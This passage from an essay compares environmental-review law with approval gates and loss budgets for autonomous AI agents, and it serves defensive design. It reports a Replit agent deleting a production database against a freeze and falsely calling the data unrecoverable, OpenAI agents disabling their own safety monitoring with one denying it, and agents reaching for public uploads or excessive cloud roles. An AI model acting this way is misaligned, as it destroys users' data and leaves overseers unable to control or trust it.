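In its April 2026 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) kept its position that an extraordinary circumstance does not by itself rule out an exclusion. An agency that applies an exclusion despite such a circumstance should briefly record why it thinks significant harm is unlikely. Agencies may set stricter rules for themselves.

USDA defines an extraordinary circumstance more narrowly but reaches nearly the same result. Officials must examine a wetland in the project area, but it becomes an extraordinary circumstance only if the project would affect it and the official either expects the effect to be significant or is reasonably unsure. USDA's version is better in one respect, because doubt about the size of the effect is enough to require an environmental assessment. CEQ's test is whether significant harm is likely, and an official who has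 no idea what a project would do to a wetland might honestly answer no.

A federal appeals court took this position in *Rhodes v. Johnson* (1998), when it read the Forest Service's handbook to mean that a listed resource on the site was enough to require an assessment. The agency later changed its instructions to staff in its *Clarification of Extraordinary Circumstances for Categories of Actions Excluded From Documentation* (2002).

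The best argument for the position is that sensitive features are common. Almost any large piece of forest contains a stream or an old campsite, so if their presence alone required review, the agency could hardly ever use an exclusion, even to replace a sign.

Even if each check in an agent's approval gate rarely flags a harmless action, many checks together can send a lot of harmless actions to review. The Denali Commission, a federal agency that pays for infrastructure in Alaska, lists 12 extraordinary circumstances in its rule *Categorical exclusions* that can make a normally exempt action need review. Suppose a gate had 12 such checks, and each independently flagged 1 percent of harmless actions. About 11 percent of harmless actions would then trigger at least one check. If the purchasing agent takes 475 actions a day that would otherwise run without a prompt, about 54 of them would go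 back to the owner, who already has 25 to review.

Critics can reply that an environmental assessment exists to find out how large an effect will be, so an official who decides beforehand that the effect on a wetland would be small has skipped the study that would show it. The official may also know less about the place than its neighbors do. The Forest Service used to have to seek outside views on every proposed action, including excluded ones, but USDA has dropped that requirement because it isn't in the statute. Someone who knows where the birds nest may now not hear about a trail repair until work begins.

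The Denali Commission takes the stricter approach. Its staff can't use an exclusion if an extraordinary circumstance exists, unless they resolve the problem through another regulatory process. Its list of extraordinary circumstances also includes any project larger than is normal for its category, a check that might have caught the 16,000 acres of thinning in Oregon.

CEQ seems right that finding a wetland should lead to a closer look rather than automatically to a longer study. But the closer look does little good if officials can choose what to look for and outsiders can't correct them. Software can avoid much of this conflict because its checks take almost no time or computing power. An approval gate can run every check on every action and prompt the owner only if the action would affect something the checks find. If a folder contains payroll records and the agent renames a different file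 in it, the owner doesn't need a prompt.

### California's exceptions

California's environmental review law has categorical exemptions that work much like federal exclusions. The California Code of Regulations' *Exceptions* lists six situations in which an exemption may not apply. For most of them, officials have to consider the project's effects, such as possible damage to a historic building. But a project on a listed hazardous waste site loses its exemption because of its location alone.

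The most disputed exception applies when there is a "reasonable possibility" of a significant effect "due to unusual circumstances". The Supreme Court of California considered its meaning in *Berkeley Hillside Preservation v. City of Berkeley* (2015). A couple wanted to build a 6,478-square-foot house with a 10-car garage on a steep, wooded lot. The city exempted the house from review as a single-family home and as development within a built-up area. Neighbors sued, relying on an engineer who said the slope could move in an earthquake.

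A lower court had ruled for the neighbors, holding that a possible significant effect is itself an unusual circumstance. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that if any plausible evidence of harm defeated an exemption, exemptions would be useless, because a project with no such evidence against it doesn't need an exemption.

The court gave opponents two ways to defeat an exemption. They can show that the project has some unusual feature, such as its size or location, and then need only a fair argument that this feature might cause significant harm. If the project has no unusual feature, they have to show that it *will* cause significant harm, which is much harder.

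Whether a project is unusual depends on what it is compared with. The neighbors counted only 17 houses over 6,000 square feet among more than 17,000 in Berkeley, while the city counted 68 dwellings of that size. The Supreme Court let cities consider nearby conditions, so a very large house may be ordinary on a street of similar houses. It also held that the engineer couldn't base his prediction on work the city had not approved. The neighbors lost when the case went back to the California Court of Appeal.

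Justice Liu agreed with sending the case back but thought the two-part test was needlessly complicated. He reasoned that if projects in a category normally do no significant harm, one that might is already unusual. He argued that exemptions would still be useful under this reading, because an exempt project would avoid an initial study and a written finding, and its opponents would have to produce the evidence.

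The majority's test suits an approval gate fairly well. The gate should need strong evidence of a problem before it interrupts anyone about an ordinary payment, but weak evidence should be enough if the supplier's bank details changed yesterday. Liu's objection matters when a whole category has a danger that nobody has noticed, because the dangerous case may look exactly like the others.

California also withdraws an exemption when successive projects of the same type in the same place would together have a significant effect. Officials don't have to guess at future projects, though. In *Aptos Residents Assn. v. County of Santa Cruz*, opponents of a set of small wireless transmitters relied on secondhand reports that another company might want to install some too. The California Court of Appeal called this speculation and upheld the exemption. This kind of rule is easier to apply at a gate,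 which can count the payments already made to the same account this week.

### The Deepwater Horizon well

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while its crew was temporarily closing Macondo, an exploratory well in 4,992 feet of water. Eleven workers died. Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman estimate that nearly 5 million barrels of oil spilled over 86 days, though other estimates are lower.

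According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* (2011), the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, had considered environmental effects relevant to the well four times. It had written two full impact statements and an environmental assessment for earlier stages, such as offering areas of the sea for lease. The fourth review, for BP's exploration plan, was a categorical exclusion. It was the controversial one because exploration is the first stage that involves drilling.

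The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common. It covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf, except those in "relatively untested deep water" or those using new or unusual technology. By 2009 companies had drilled many wells at such depths, and the agency treated BP's plan as routine, apparently following its own procedures.

It also relied on *tiering*, in which a later review builds on earlier, broader ones instead of repeating them. Tiering is sensible if one of the reviews examines the main danger, but Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) describes the spill analysis in the early reviews as cursory and too optimistic. BP's spill response plan considered a much larger disaster, but it was separate from the environmental review. Reviewers at each stage could leave the risk of a major blowout to another document.

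The official inquiry was the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ)'s *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010). Because of pending lawsuits, CEQ did not judge whether the reviews had been adequate and focused on improving the process. CEQ recommended that the agency reconsider its exclusions, carefully review individual deepwater wells using site-specific information, and track promises to reduce harm, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report*. The Department of the Interior announced a formal review of its offshore exclusions and limited their use in the meantime, so most new deepwater wells needed at least an environmental assessment.

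Houck (2011), in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, argues that regulatory programs under three separate laws, including NEPA, already called for regulators to consider the worst case. If so, the category regulators used let them skip a study of a possible catastrophe that they had a duty to carry out.

A check for extraordinary circumstances would probably not have helped. The Interior Department already had a list of them, which the Bureau of Land Management's *Extraordinary Circumstances* reproduces, and the first item was a significant effect on public health or safety. But an official would have judged such an effect unlikely at this well, as at every other well in the Gulf. Under California's majority test, opponents would have had to find something unusual about Macondo or prove that it would blow out. Under Liu's test, a fair argument that a blowout was possible might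 have been enough, but the same argument would have applied to nearly every deepwater well, which would have been a good reason to take deepwater wells out of the category. Judge McShane's point in *Oregon Wild*, that case-by-case checks can't justify an unsupported category, applies here.

### A harmless category with one disaster in it

Suppose a regulator approves 5,000 exploration plans under one exclusion. In each of 4,999 cases, the drilling does $100,000 of damage. In the remaining case, a blowout does $60 billion of damage, a little less than the 2010 spill cost BP.

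| | Number of plans | Damage from each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wells | 4,999 | $100,000 | About $0.5 billion |
| Blowout | 1 | $60 billion | $60 billion |

The category causes little or no harm 99.98 percent of the time, which easily meets CEQ's reading of "normally". But the single blowout accounts for more than 99 percent of the damage, and it raises the average damage per plan to about $12.1 million, or 121 times the damage from a typical well.

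If a closer study costs $200,000 per plan, studying all 5,000 plans costs $1 billion. The studies would pay for themselves if they reduced the expected damage from blowouts by one-sixtieth, even though 4,999 of them would find nothing important.

The arithmetic is more certain than whether they would have done so. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors, including a poor cement job and a misread pressure test. Nobody writing an environmental assessment in 2009 could have foreseen these mistakes. But an assessment that seriously considered a blowout might have led the government to require equipment for capping a well at that depth, which the industry didn't have ready. If damage grows in proportion to time, shortening the 86-day leak by about a day and a half would have repaid the whole $1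 billion.

Allow rules can hide the same problem. Suppose the purchasing company lets its agent delete temporary files without asking, and the agent makes 10,000 deletions. Mistakes and inconvenience from 9,999 of them cost an average of 10 cents per deletion, or about $1,000 in total. The other deletion removes the only copy of the customer records and costs the company $100,000.

The owner would probably not detect the danger from a record of past deletions. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each time, the owner would see 450 deletions in a row without it about 96 percent of the time. A record of that length was enough for a $300 payment rule, but it is far too short here because nothing limits how much damage a deletion can do.

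A better gate would check whether each file has another copy and prompt the owner only when it doesn't. If 1 percent of the 10,000 files have no other copy, the owner gets 100 prompts, which cost $200, and one of them concerns the customer records. Prompting for every deletion would cost $20,000, and the owner would have to notice the one bad prompt among 10,000. The check works because the danger here, unlike the danger at Macondo, has a visible sign, which is the lack of another copy.

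### Checks that look at the situation

Anthropic has added checks of this kind to auto mode. In Git, a version control system, the command "git reset --hard" returns files to an earlier saved version and discards any changes made since then. The command is harmless if everything is saved, but it can destroy an afternoon's work if a programmer hasn't saved that work to Git. According to Anthropic, the classifier now receives a report of what is unsaved before auto mode decides on such a command.

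Auto mode also checks where code is going. Uploading code to the team's private repository is routine, while uploading the same code to a public one may reveal trade secrets. The command can look almost the same in both cases, so the gate looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

Three incidents inside Anthropic show how an agent doing an ordinary task can attempt an action that needs review. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped all three, but Anthropic chose these examples,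 so they can't be used to estimate how often its checks work.

The purchasing company could add a few checks to its allow rules:

| Action the rules normally allow | What the gate looks up | When it stops the action |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a supplier's file | Which field would change | The field is the bank account number |
| Deleting a temporary file | Whether another copy exists | This is the only copy |
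| Paying an invoice under $300 | When the supplier's bank details last changed | They changed in the past 30 days |
| Emailing an order | Whether the company has used the address before | The address is new |

The gate can stop an action without immediately prompting the owner. If a supplier's bank details changed 12 days ago, the gate can look for a record that someone confirmed the change by telephone. If it finds one, the payment can go ahead, much as an agency can still use an exclusion after examining the wetland. If the gate can't determine whether the change was confirmed, it should prompt the owner. USDA's rule on uncertainty is the better model here, because a gate that treats a failed lookup as confirmation will let payments through just when something unusual is happening.

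These checks catch only the dangers that someone has thought of. To write a check for the only copy of a file, someone must first imagine that a temporary folder might hold one. Limiting losses helps with some of the dangers nobody anticipated. If the gate moves deleted files to a folder that empties after 60 days, the owner has time to recover the customer records even if every check fails.

### Actions that standing permission never covers

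The gate should block a few actions regardless of the circumstances. Anthropic calls these *hard denies*. In auto mode, the classifier can never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user has asked for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denies.

California's rule on hazardous waste sites has a similar advantage, because an official who only checks whether an address is on a list can't reason their way to an exception. A hard deny also prevents the classifier's most common error, mistaking a user's words for permission.

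A hard deny also stops legitimate work, so it is best for actions that could do great harm and that people rarely need an agent to take. Suppose the purchasing company's owner deletes old backups by hand twice a year, which takes 10 minutes each time and costs $20 a year in total. If the agent had permission to delete backups, and there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that it would do so wrongly and cause a $100,000 loss, the expected loss would be $100 a year. That is more than the $20 cost of doing the work by hand, so the hard deny is worth having. A hard deny on all deletions would save little more and would constantly interrupt the agent, which might tempt the owner to turn off the gate.

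### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's *production database*, the live one with real records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin tried to restore it anyway and succeeded.

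Programming agents change databases all the time, and most of these changes are harmless because they affect a practice copy with invented data. A rule allowing database commands could have had a long, clean record before this incident. This case was different because the database was live and its owner had ordered a freeze. A gate could have checked for both, but the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, so nothing enforced it when the agent failed to follow it.

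Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating practice databases from live ones automatically. This separation is better than asking for approval before each risky command, because if the agent can't reach the live database during ordinary work, nobody has to spot the dangerous command among hundreds of similar ones.

The false report about recovery also matters, because someone who believed it might have given up on data that was still there. A gate should check the backup system to find out what people can restore, rather than rely on the agent.

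### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation.

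The motive makes little difference to the design of a gate. Weakening a monitor may require only an ordinary settings change and does no direct damage, so a gate that estimates only the immediate loss would rate it as trivial. But suppose the purchasing company's gate prevents an average of $200 in losses a week. If the agent turns off the gate and nobody notices for 10 weeks, the expected loss is $2,000, and the company is also exposed to any rare disaster the gate would have stopped.

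Changes to the gate, its rules and its logs belong on the list of hard denies. An agent that can edit the gate can also edit any rule inside it, so the owner should keep all three under an account that the agent can't use, and change them personally. The owner can also have separate software propose a harmless test payment each morning, one that the gate should block. If the gate lets it through, the agent's other payments should wait until someone finds out why.

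## Small effects that add up

A gate that checks each action separately can let an agent do serious harm even if every individual decision is correct. Each of the purchasing agent's 500 daily actions may be too minor to justify an approval prompt, but their combined effect over a month can be significant. Environmental lawyers call the combined effect of separate actions a *cumulative effect*, whether or not the actions share a plan. When the steps are parts of one act, such as a large payment sent in ten pieces, there is also the question of whether to judge them as one.

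### Sums, chances and thresholds

The simplest cumulative effect is a sum of losses. Suppose the purchasing agent pays $6 extra for express delivery on every order. Nobody would interrupt the owner over $6, but at 15 orders a day it comes to $90 a day, or $22,500 a year. A running total with a $500 limit would catch it on the sixth day.

Small chances of a large loss are harder to notice, because the company loses nothing until the error happens. If each action has a chance *p* of causing a serious error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is:

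**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious error, the purchasing agent has about a 5 percent chance of causing at least one in a day. The chance rises to about 63 percent over 10,000 actions, which take the agent 20 working days, and to nearly 100 percent over a year. To keep the yearly chance below 5 percent, the owner would need an error rate of about 1 in 2.4 million actions, which is far too low to confirm from past records. Limiting how much each error can cost is more realistic.

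The 63 percent figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses the same formula to combine risk scores for the steps of an agent's run, and proves that the result lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all the risks. The actual chance of at least one error also lies within those bounds, however closely related the errors are. For the 10,000 actions, the bounds are 0.01 percent and 100 percent. If all the errors would come from one cause, such as a corrupted price list, the company has a 0.01 percent chance of getting all 10,000 actions wrong in a month, and otherwise makes no errors. The expected number of errors is one whether or not the errors are independent.

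Sometimes a small action does harm because it crosses a threshold. Suppose a supplier lets the company owe up to $25,000 and stops all deliveries above that. The company owes $24,980 when the agent orders $40 of printer toner, and the supplier holds back the steel that the company needs tomorrow. The same order would have been harmless a week earlier, so to catch it, the gate has to check how much the company already owes.

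### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described a more awkward problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). The passenger railway was the only reliable way in and out of Ithaca, New York, in all weather, and people valued having it. But on ordinary days most travelers preferred to drive or fly, so the railway lost money and stopped running. Travelers had only chosen how to make each trip, and nobody had decided whether the service was worth the cost of keeping it.

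Each of those choices benefited the person who made it, so adding up losses would not have revealed the problem. The purchasing agent could cause a similar problem by always buying from the cheapest supplier. If a large online seller is usually a few dollars cheaper, the local supplier may close after two years, leaving the company with nobody who can deliver a part the same afternoon, even though every order saved money. The owner could catch this by checking each supplier's share of spending every few months and asking whether they would have chosen that result.

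### Coal leases and a quiet park

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups tried to make the government consider many small decisions together. The Department of the Interior was approving coal leases and mining plans one by one in the northern Great Plains, and the groups wanted a single environmental impact statement for the whole region. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a statement for a proposed action, and officials had proposed local projects and a national leasing program but no plan for the region. The Court added that without a regional plan, nobody could predict how much mining there would be, so officials would have nothing definite to analyze in a regional statement. But it accepted that an agency must consider related proposals together when they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect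 on a region.

An approval gate has the same gap. The purchasing agent proposes one order at a time, never a plan to spend $200,000 with a single supplier in a year, so a gate that reviews only proposals never checks the total. The owner can supply the missing plan by setting a budget.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) defined cumulative effects broadly in its 1978 regulations. Agencies had to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. The definition covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". California's exception for successive projects is narrower.

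*Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, illustrates the definition. The city of St. George, Utah, wanted to replace its airport, about 25 miles from Zion National Park. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) predicted that in 2008 the new airport would send 54 flights a day over or near the park on established routes, compared with 48 from the old one. About 250 flights from elsewhere also used those routes, so the six extra flights would be roughly 2 percent of the total. The FAA concluded that the added noise was negligible. In its assessment, it addressed cumulative effects in one sentence, saying there were none.

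The judges allowed that this might be "a splendid incremental analysis" but sent the case back because the FAA had not evaluated the total noise. They quoted *Hanly*, the Manhattan jail case, on "the straw that breaks the back of the environmental camel". They also set out what an agency should identify:

1. the area that would feel the project's effects;
2. the effects expected there from the project;
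3. other past, present and foreseeable actions that affect the same area;
4. the effects of those other actions;
5. the overall effect if everything accumulates.

The ruling delayed the project but did not stop it. The FAA approved the airport again in 2006, according to Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Issues Record of Decision Approving Construction of New St. George, Utah* (2006).

CEQ deleted its definition of cumulative effects in 2020, restored it in 2022, and removed it with the rest of its regulations in 2025. NEPA itself does not mention cumulative effects, and *2025 NEPA Case Law Update* (Danko, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a presentation for environmental professionals, describes them as "formerly" a category of impact.

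### What *Seven County* decided

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The D.C. Circuit faulted the Board for not fully analyzing the additional oil drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, though three justices gave different reasons.

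The majority required deference to the agency's reasonable choices about how detailed a study is and how far it follows indirect effects. A flawed statement does not automatically cancel a project, unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject the project.

An agency may leave out the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, even if it can foresee those effects and they would not happen without the project under review. The Board also had a second reason to leave out the effects of oil wells and refineries, because it has no power to regulate them.

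An agency still has to study the effects of the project itself, including some that appear later or far away. For example, it must consider runoff from a construction site that kills fish many miles downstream. The Court also recognized that it can be unclear whether projects built close together and at the same time, such as a ski resort and the houses next to it, count as one project. The agency must decide, and courts should accept any reasonable answer.

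The Court did not rule on the problem in *Grand Canyon Trust*, where existing noise affected how much harm the new flights might do. The D.C. Circuit had said that, even without CEQ's definition, it was hard to see how an agency could call new noise insignificant without evaluating the existing noise. That reasoning still seems valid, because a project's own effect on a park depends partly on the park's condition. But courts now give agencies much more freedom to decide how thoroughly to examine that condition.

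Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three justices who did not join the majority opinion, relied on a narrower ground. The Board could not legally reject the railway because of what other companies would do with the oil, so studying those effects could not have changed its decision. An agency with more authority to prevent harm would have a greater duty to study it. By the same principle, a company has little excuse for ignoring the accumulated effects of its autonomous agents, since it can stop any action they propose.

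Danko and colleagues report that agencies won 56 percent of the NEPA appeals decided earlier in 2025, before the ruling, and 92 percent of those decided afterward. There were only 16 opinions before the ruling and about a dozen after it, and the mix of agencies differed, so the ruling may account for only part of the rise. Lazarus (2025) points out in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* that environmental plaintiffs have lost all 18 of the Supreme Court's NEPA decisions.

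### The case for a narrower duty

The majority's main practical argument is that a duty to study connected projects has no natural end. An airport may lead to a highway, and a pipeline may lead to a power plant. If opponents can sue over any connection an agency leaves out, agencies will write longer studies to protect themselves, and builders will abandon some useful projects. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* similarly criticizes some lower courts for turning a duty to prepare a report into a powerful way to block infrastructure projects.

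The Court also thought it unfair to make a modest project a "scapegoat" for everything that follows from it. This complaint has some merit where harm depends on a threshold. If 20 factories have polluted a river almost enough to kill its fish, a twenty-first may kill them even though it adds no more waste than each of the others. Blaming the newest factory for all the dead fish would be unfair and would reward whoever built first.

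But if every agency leaves out everyone else's projects, the total may be nobody's responsibility. The Board estimated that the oil production made possible by the railway could account for 0.04 to 0.1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A share that small is easy to dismiss, and so is nearly every other project's share. Yet the railway was closely connected to those emissions, since its backers expected it mainly to carry that oil. Dobkin also warns that when different agencies approve parts of one energy supply chain, there may be no agency that reviews the whole chain.

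Endless analysis is much less of a worry for a company's own agents, because the company already has the records and a computer can add a payment to a running total in a few millionths of a second. The worry still applies to actions the company can't see. For example, its agent has no practical way of knowing whether 40 other companies' agents are about to order from the same small supplier.

The scapegoat argument is also weaker at a gate. The gate refuses the last order before a limit because that is the only order it can still stop, which doesn't imply that the order was worse than the others. If the last order might be the important one, the owner can reserve part of the budget for urgent purchases.

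### A budget for losses nobody can recover

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a running account of the losses a group of agents could cause. Its example is a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company can tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day. One morning, news of a price rise gives every agent a good reason to buy at once. Each order is within the agent's limit, but together the orders may commit the company to far more than anybody approved.

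The proposed system works as follows:

1. An agent proposes an action. A program that the agent can't change works out what type of action it is from evidence such as the tool and the payment service. The agent therefore can't pass off a final payment as a refundable one. If the program doesn't recognize the action, it uses the most expensive type that might fit.
2. The program calculates a *charge*, a cautious estimate of the residual loss.
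3. The program adds the charge to the current balance. If the result would exceed the limit for that agent, its larger task or the whole company, the program refuses the action. Otherwise it reserves the amount.
4. When the action is complete, the program records the charge as spent. If the agent cancels the action, the program returns the charge to the budget.

A person can still approve a refused action. The program then records the charge in a separate account for exceptions, so the ordinary limit does not change.

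In the simulation, the company recovers an average of 75 percent of a purchase's price if it has to reverse the purchase, so the average residual loss is 25 percent. Some purchases go worse than average. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore charge 52 percent of the price, a figure that the actual loss should exceed only 5 percent of the time. If every purchase costs $15,000, each charge is $7,800, and the ledger looks like this:

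| Purchase | Charge | Total if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $7,800 | $7,800 | Allowed |
| 2nd | $7,800 | $15,600 | Allowed |
| 31st | $7,800 | $241,800 | Allowed |
| 32nd | $7,800 | $249,600 | Allowed |
| 33rd | $7,800 | $257,400 | Refused |

The 32 purchases cost $480,000 in total. Their combined residual loss averages $120,000, which is just under half the limit and leaves room for a larger loss if luck is bad.

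The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. For 50 of them, a price alert makes each agent 100 times as likely to propose a purchase, so the agents make about 125 proposals during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. When the gate checked each purchase separately, it approved every one, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. The company stayed within its limit in every run with the shared budget.

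The excess grew with the number of agents, because the limit on each agent stayed the same while the company's tolerance did not rise:

| Agents | Average loss with separate checks |
|---|---|
| 10 | Within the $250,000 limit |
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit, or $600,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 times the limit, or about $2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 48 times the limit, or $12 million |

With the shared budget, the average loss stayed near 48 percent of the limit for every size of fleet.

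The researchers also tested an attacker who splits one large transfer into many orders, each below the $50,000 cap. Checking each order separately let through the full $1.5 million. The budget let through only $459,000, however small the orders were, because the charge depends on the amount transferred and not on the number of orders. When the researchers also limited each agent to 5 percent of the budget, 40 agents working together could move only $200,000.

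A *circuit breaker*, which stops all the agents once the company's observed losses reach the limit, worked less well. When it received reports of losses immediately, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the reports came 50 time steps late, losses ended at 2.2 times the limit, nearly as bad as having no shared control. Companies often learn about losses late, so an alarm based on bank statements can't replace a check before payment.

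The budget also stopped useful work. It allowed all the ordinary purchases before the price alert but only 14 percent of those that the alert caused, and afterward little of it was left for routine orders until the next day. Letting a person approve up to 50 further actions restored 93 percent of the later work and added $75,000 of possible loss, which the company had chosen to accept. Doubling the budget instead caused the company to exceed its tolerance in up to a third of the runs.

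The purchasing company's $2,000 weekly limit on small payments is a cruder version of this system. It counts each payment's full price, so a refundable $200 order uses as much of the limit as a final $200 payment. In a simulated mix of refundable and final actions, weighting each type separately let the agents complete 1.8 times as much business by value as capping the full price did. A small company may still prefer the cruder limit because nobody has to estimate how much money the company would recover.

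### When the prices are wrong

These results come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the prices, the recovery rates and the timing of the alert. No company used the system. The budget guarantees only that total *charges* stay within the limit. If the charges are too low, losses can exceed the limit while the ledger still shows budget remaining.

When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cut the charges to half their proper size, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. When attackers labeled final transfers as refundable, the share rose to 77 percent. Charges that are too high do less hidden damage but block work. At four times the proper charge, the agents completed only 5 percent of the business they proposed.

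Charges are harder to set when losses are correlated. If one supplier goes bankrupt, the company may be unable to recover money on any of that day's orders. In the simulation, a shared event that cut the average recovery from 75 percent to 25 percent made losses exceed the limit in 59 percent of runs. For the 32 purchases in the ledger above, such an event would raise the average loss from $120,000 to $360,000, but the charges would still total $249,600. Raising the charges after detecting the event helped only if the system reacted almost immediately. When the system reacted 10 time steps late to an event lasting 50, the losses were no better than if it had not detected the event.

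Agents may be especially prone to taking the same action. A study examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, a single planted instruction caused the same outside action in an average of 84 percent of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks. Fifty human buyers might also react to one price alert, but they would probably not all follow the same fraudulent email.

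A company could reduce this problem by adding a limit for each common cause, such as $60,000 for orders from any one supplier. If that supplier went bankrupt, the company could then lose at most $60,000. This works only for causes that someone has thought to list.

### Harm within one task

Some harm comes from a combination of actions, so adding up the losses from each action misses it. Suppose an agent reads a private certificate, copies a line from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the company. Reading the certificate and writing the note are harmless on their own, and the email looks ordinary if the approval gate doesn't track where the text came from.

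In *G-CARB*, Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) limit harm per *episode*, meaning one complete run of a task. They object to measuring harm per action because harmless actions lower the rate. If an agent leaks a file in one of 50 actions, only 2 percent of its actions were harmful, but the file has still been leaked. When they set a gate to keep the rate per action low, it often allowed as much harm per episode as having no gate.

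Their method gives each proposed action a risk score and stops the agent if the score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they replay recorded episodes and count how many would have included harm before the gate stopped them. They then pick the most permissive threshold that satisfies:

**(harmful episodes + 1) ÷ (recorded episodes + 1) ≤ permitted rate**

With 492 recorded episodes and a permitted rate of 5 percent, the threshold can let through at most 23 harmful episodes. To score an email, the gate follows the data back through earlier actions, so it can connect the email to the certificate.

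Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 recorded episodes from each of two fairly small language models, and average harm stayed within the chosen rates. Tracing the data was less clearly useful, because a random selection of earlier records of the same size worked about as well on these episodes. Tracing helped more in artificial tests the researchers designed around such leaks. Their guarantee holds only on average and assumes that future episodes resemble the recorded ones.

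A limit per episode doesn't stop harm from adding up across episodes. If the purchasing agent completes 20 tasks a day and each has a 5 percent chance of harm, the company can expect one harmful task a day. The method also records only whether harm occurred, so a $10 mistake counts the same as a $10,000 mistake. The irreversibility budget adds up amounts across tasks and agents but, unlike this method, doesn't trace how one action makes another harmful. A company whose agents handle both money and private data has reason to use both methods.

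### Choosing the period

A weekly limit of $2,000 lets an agent spend $1,990 every week, or more than $100,000 a year. A yearly limit prevents this, but alone it would let an agent lose the whole year's allowance on the first morning. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend short periods to limit sudden bursts and longer ones to limit slow campaigns. In one of their tests, an attacker spread a theft over three periods, and 72 percent of it got through because the budget reset each time. The purchasing company could combine its weekly limit with a yearly one of, say, $20,000.

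Fixed reset dates create another loophole. If the budget resets on Monday, the agent can lose $2,000 on Friday and another $2,000 on Monday. Counting losses over the previous seven days instead prevents this.

The counting period should also match how long the effect lasts. The annoyance from a marketing email fades in days, so a weekly count per customer is reasonable. A customer's leaked address stays leaked, so the count of leaked addresses should never reset.

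### Choosing whose total to count

The total should cover every agent whose actions contribute to the loss. If a company gives each of its five agents a separate $2,000 budget, it risks losing $10,000, whether or not anyone intended that. A single shared budget avoids this but lets one faulty agent use up the money the others need. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler kept a company's total limit in force but confined a faulty group of agents to 60 percent of it. An unaffected group then completed 89 percent of its work, up from 48 percent.

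Sometimes it makes more sense to add up effects by who suffers them. In *Grand Canyon Trust*, the D.C. Circuit recalled an earlier case about offshore oil, in which the government had considered the harm to whales and salmon separately in each planning area. The animals migrate through several areas, so they would have been exposed to the combined effects. Similarly, if a company's five agents each send a customer one harmless reminder a day, the customer gets 25 in a working week. A limit on the total messages sent to each customer would catch this even when a limit on each agent's messages would not.

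### Choosing the baseline

The St. George airport dispute was largely about what to compare the new flights with. Using the FAA's predictions for 2008, and assuming that other air traffic stayed the same, three comparisons give very different results:

| Compared with | Additional flights over or near the park each day |
|---|---|
| The old airport in 2008 | 6 |
| The old airport at the time of the study | 23 |
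| No aircraft at all | 304, including about 250 from elsewhere |

The FAA's comparison with the old airport in 2008 was a sensible way to choose between the two sites, because if traffic would grow anyway, refusing the new airport would spare visitors only six flights a day. But judging whether the park is already too noisy requires counting all 304 flights.

An approval gate also needs both figures, the total and the increment. Suppose the purchasing company caps its outstanding advance payments to any one supplier at $100,000, and its staff paid $80,000 before the agent started work. A ledger that begins at zero would let the agent add another $100,000, so the owner should enter the existing $80,000 first, which leaves the agent $20,000. The total determines whether a new $15,000 payment is safe, while the company's gain from refusing it depends on the increment, which may be very little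 if an employee is going to make the same payment by hand that afternoon.

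## One consequential act divided into minor steps

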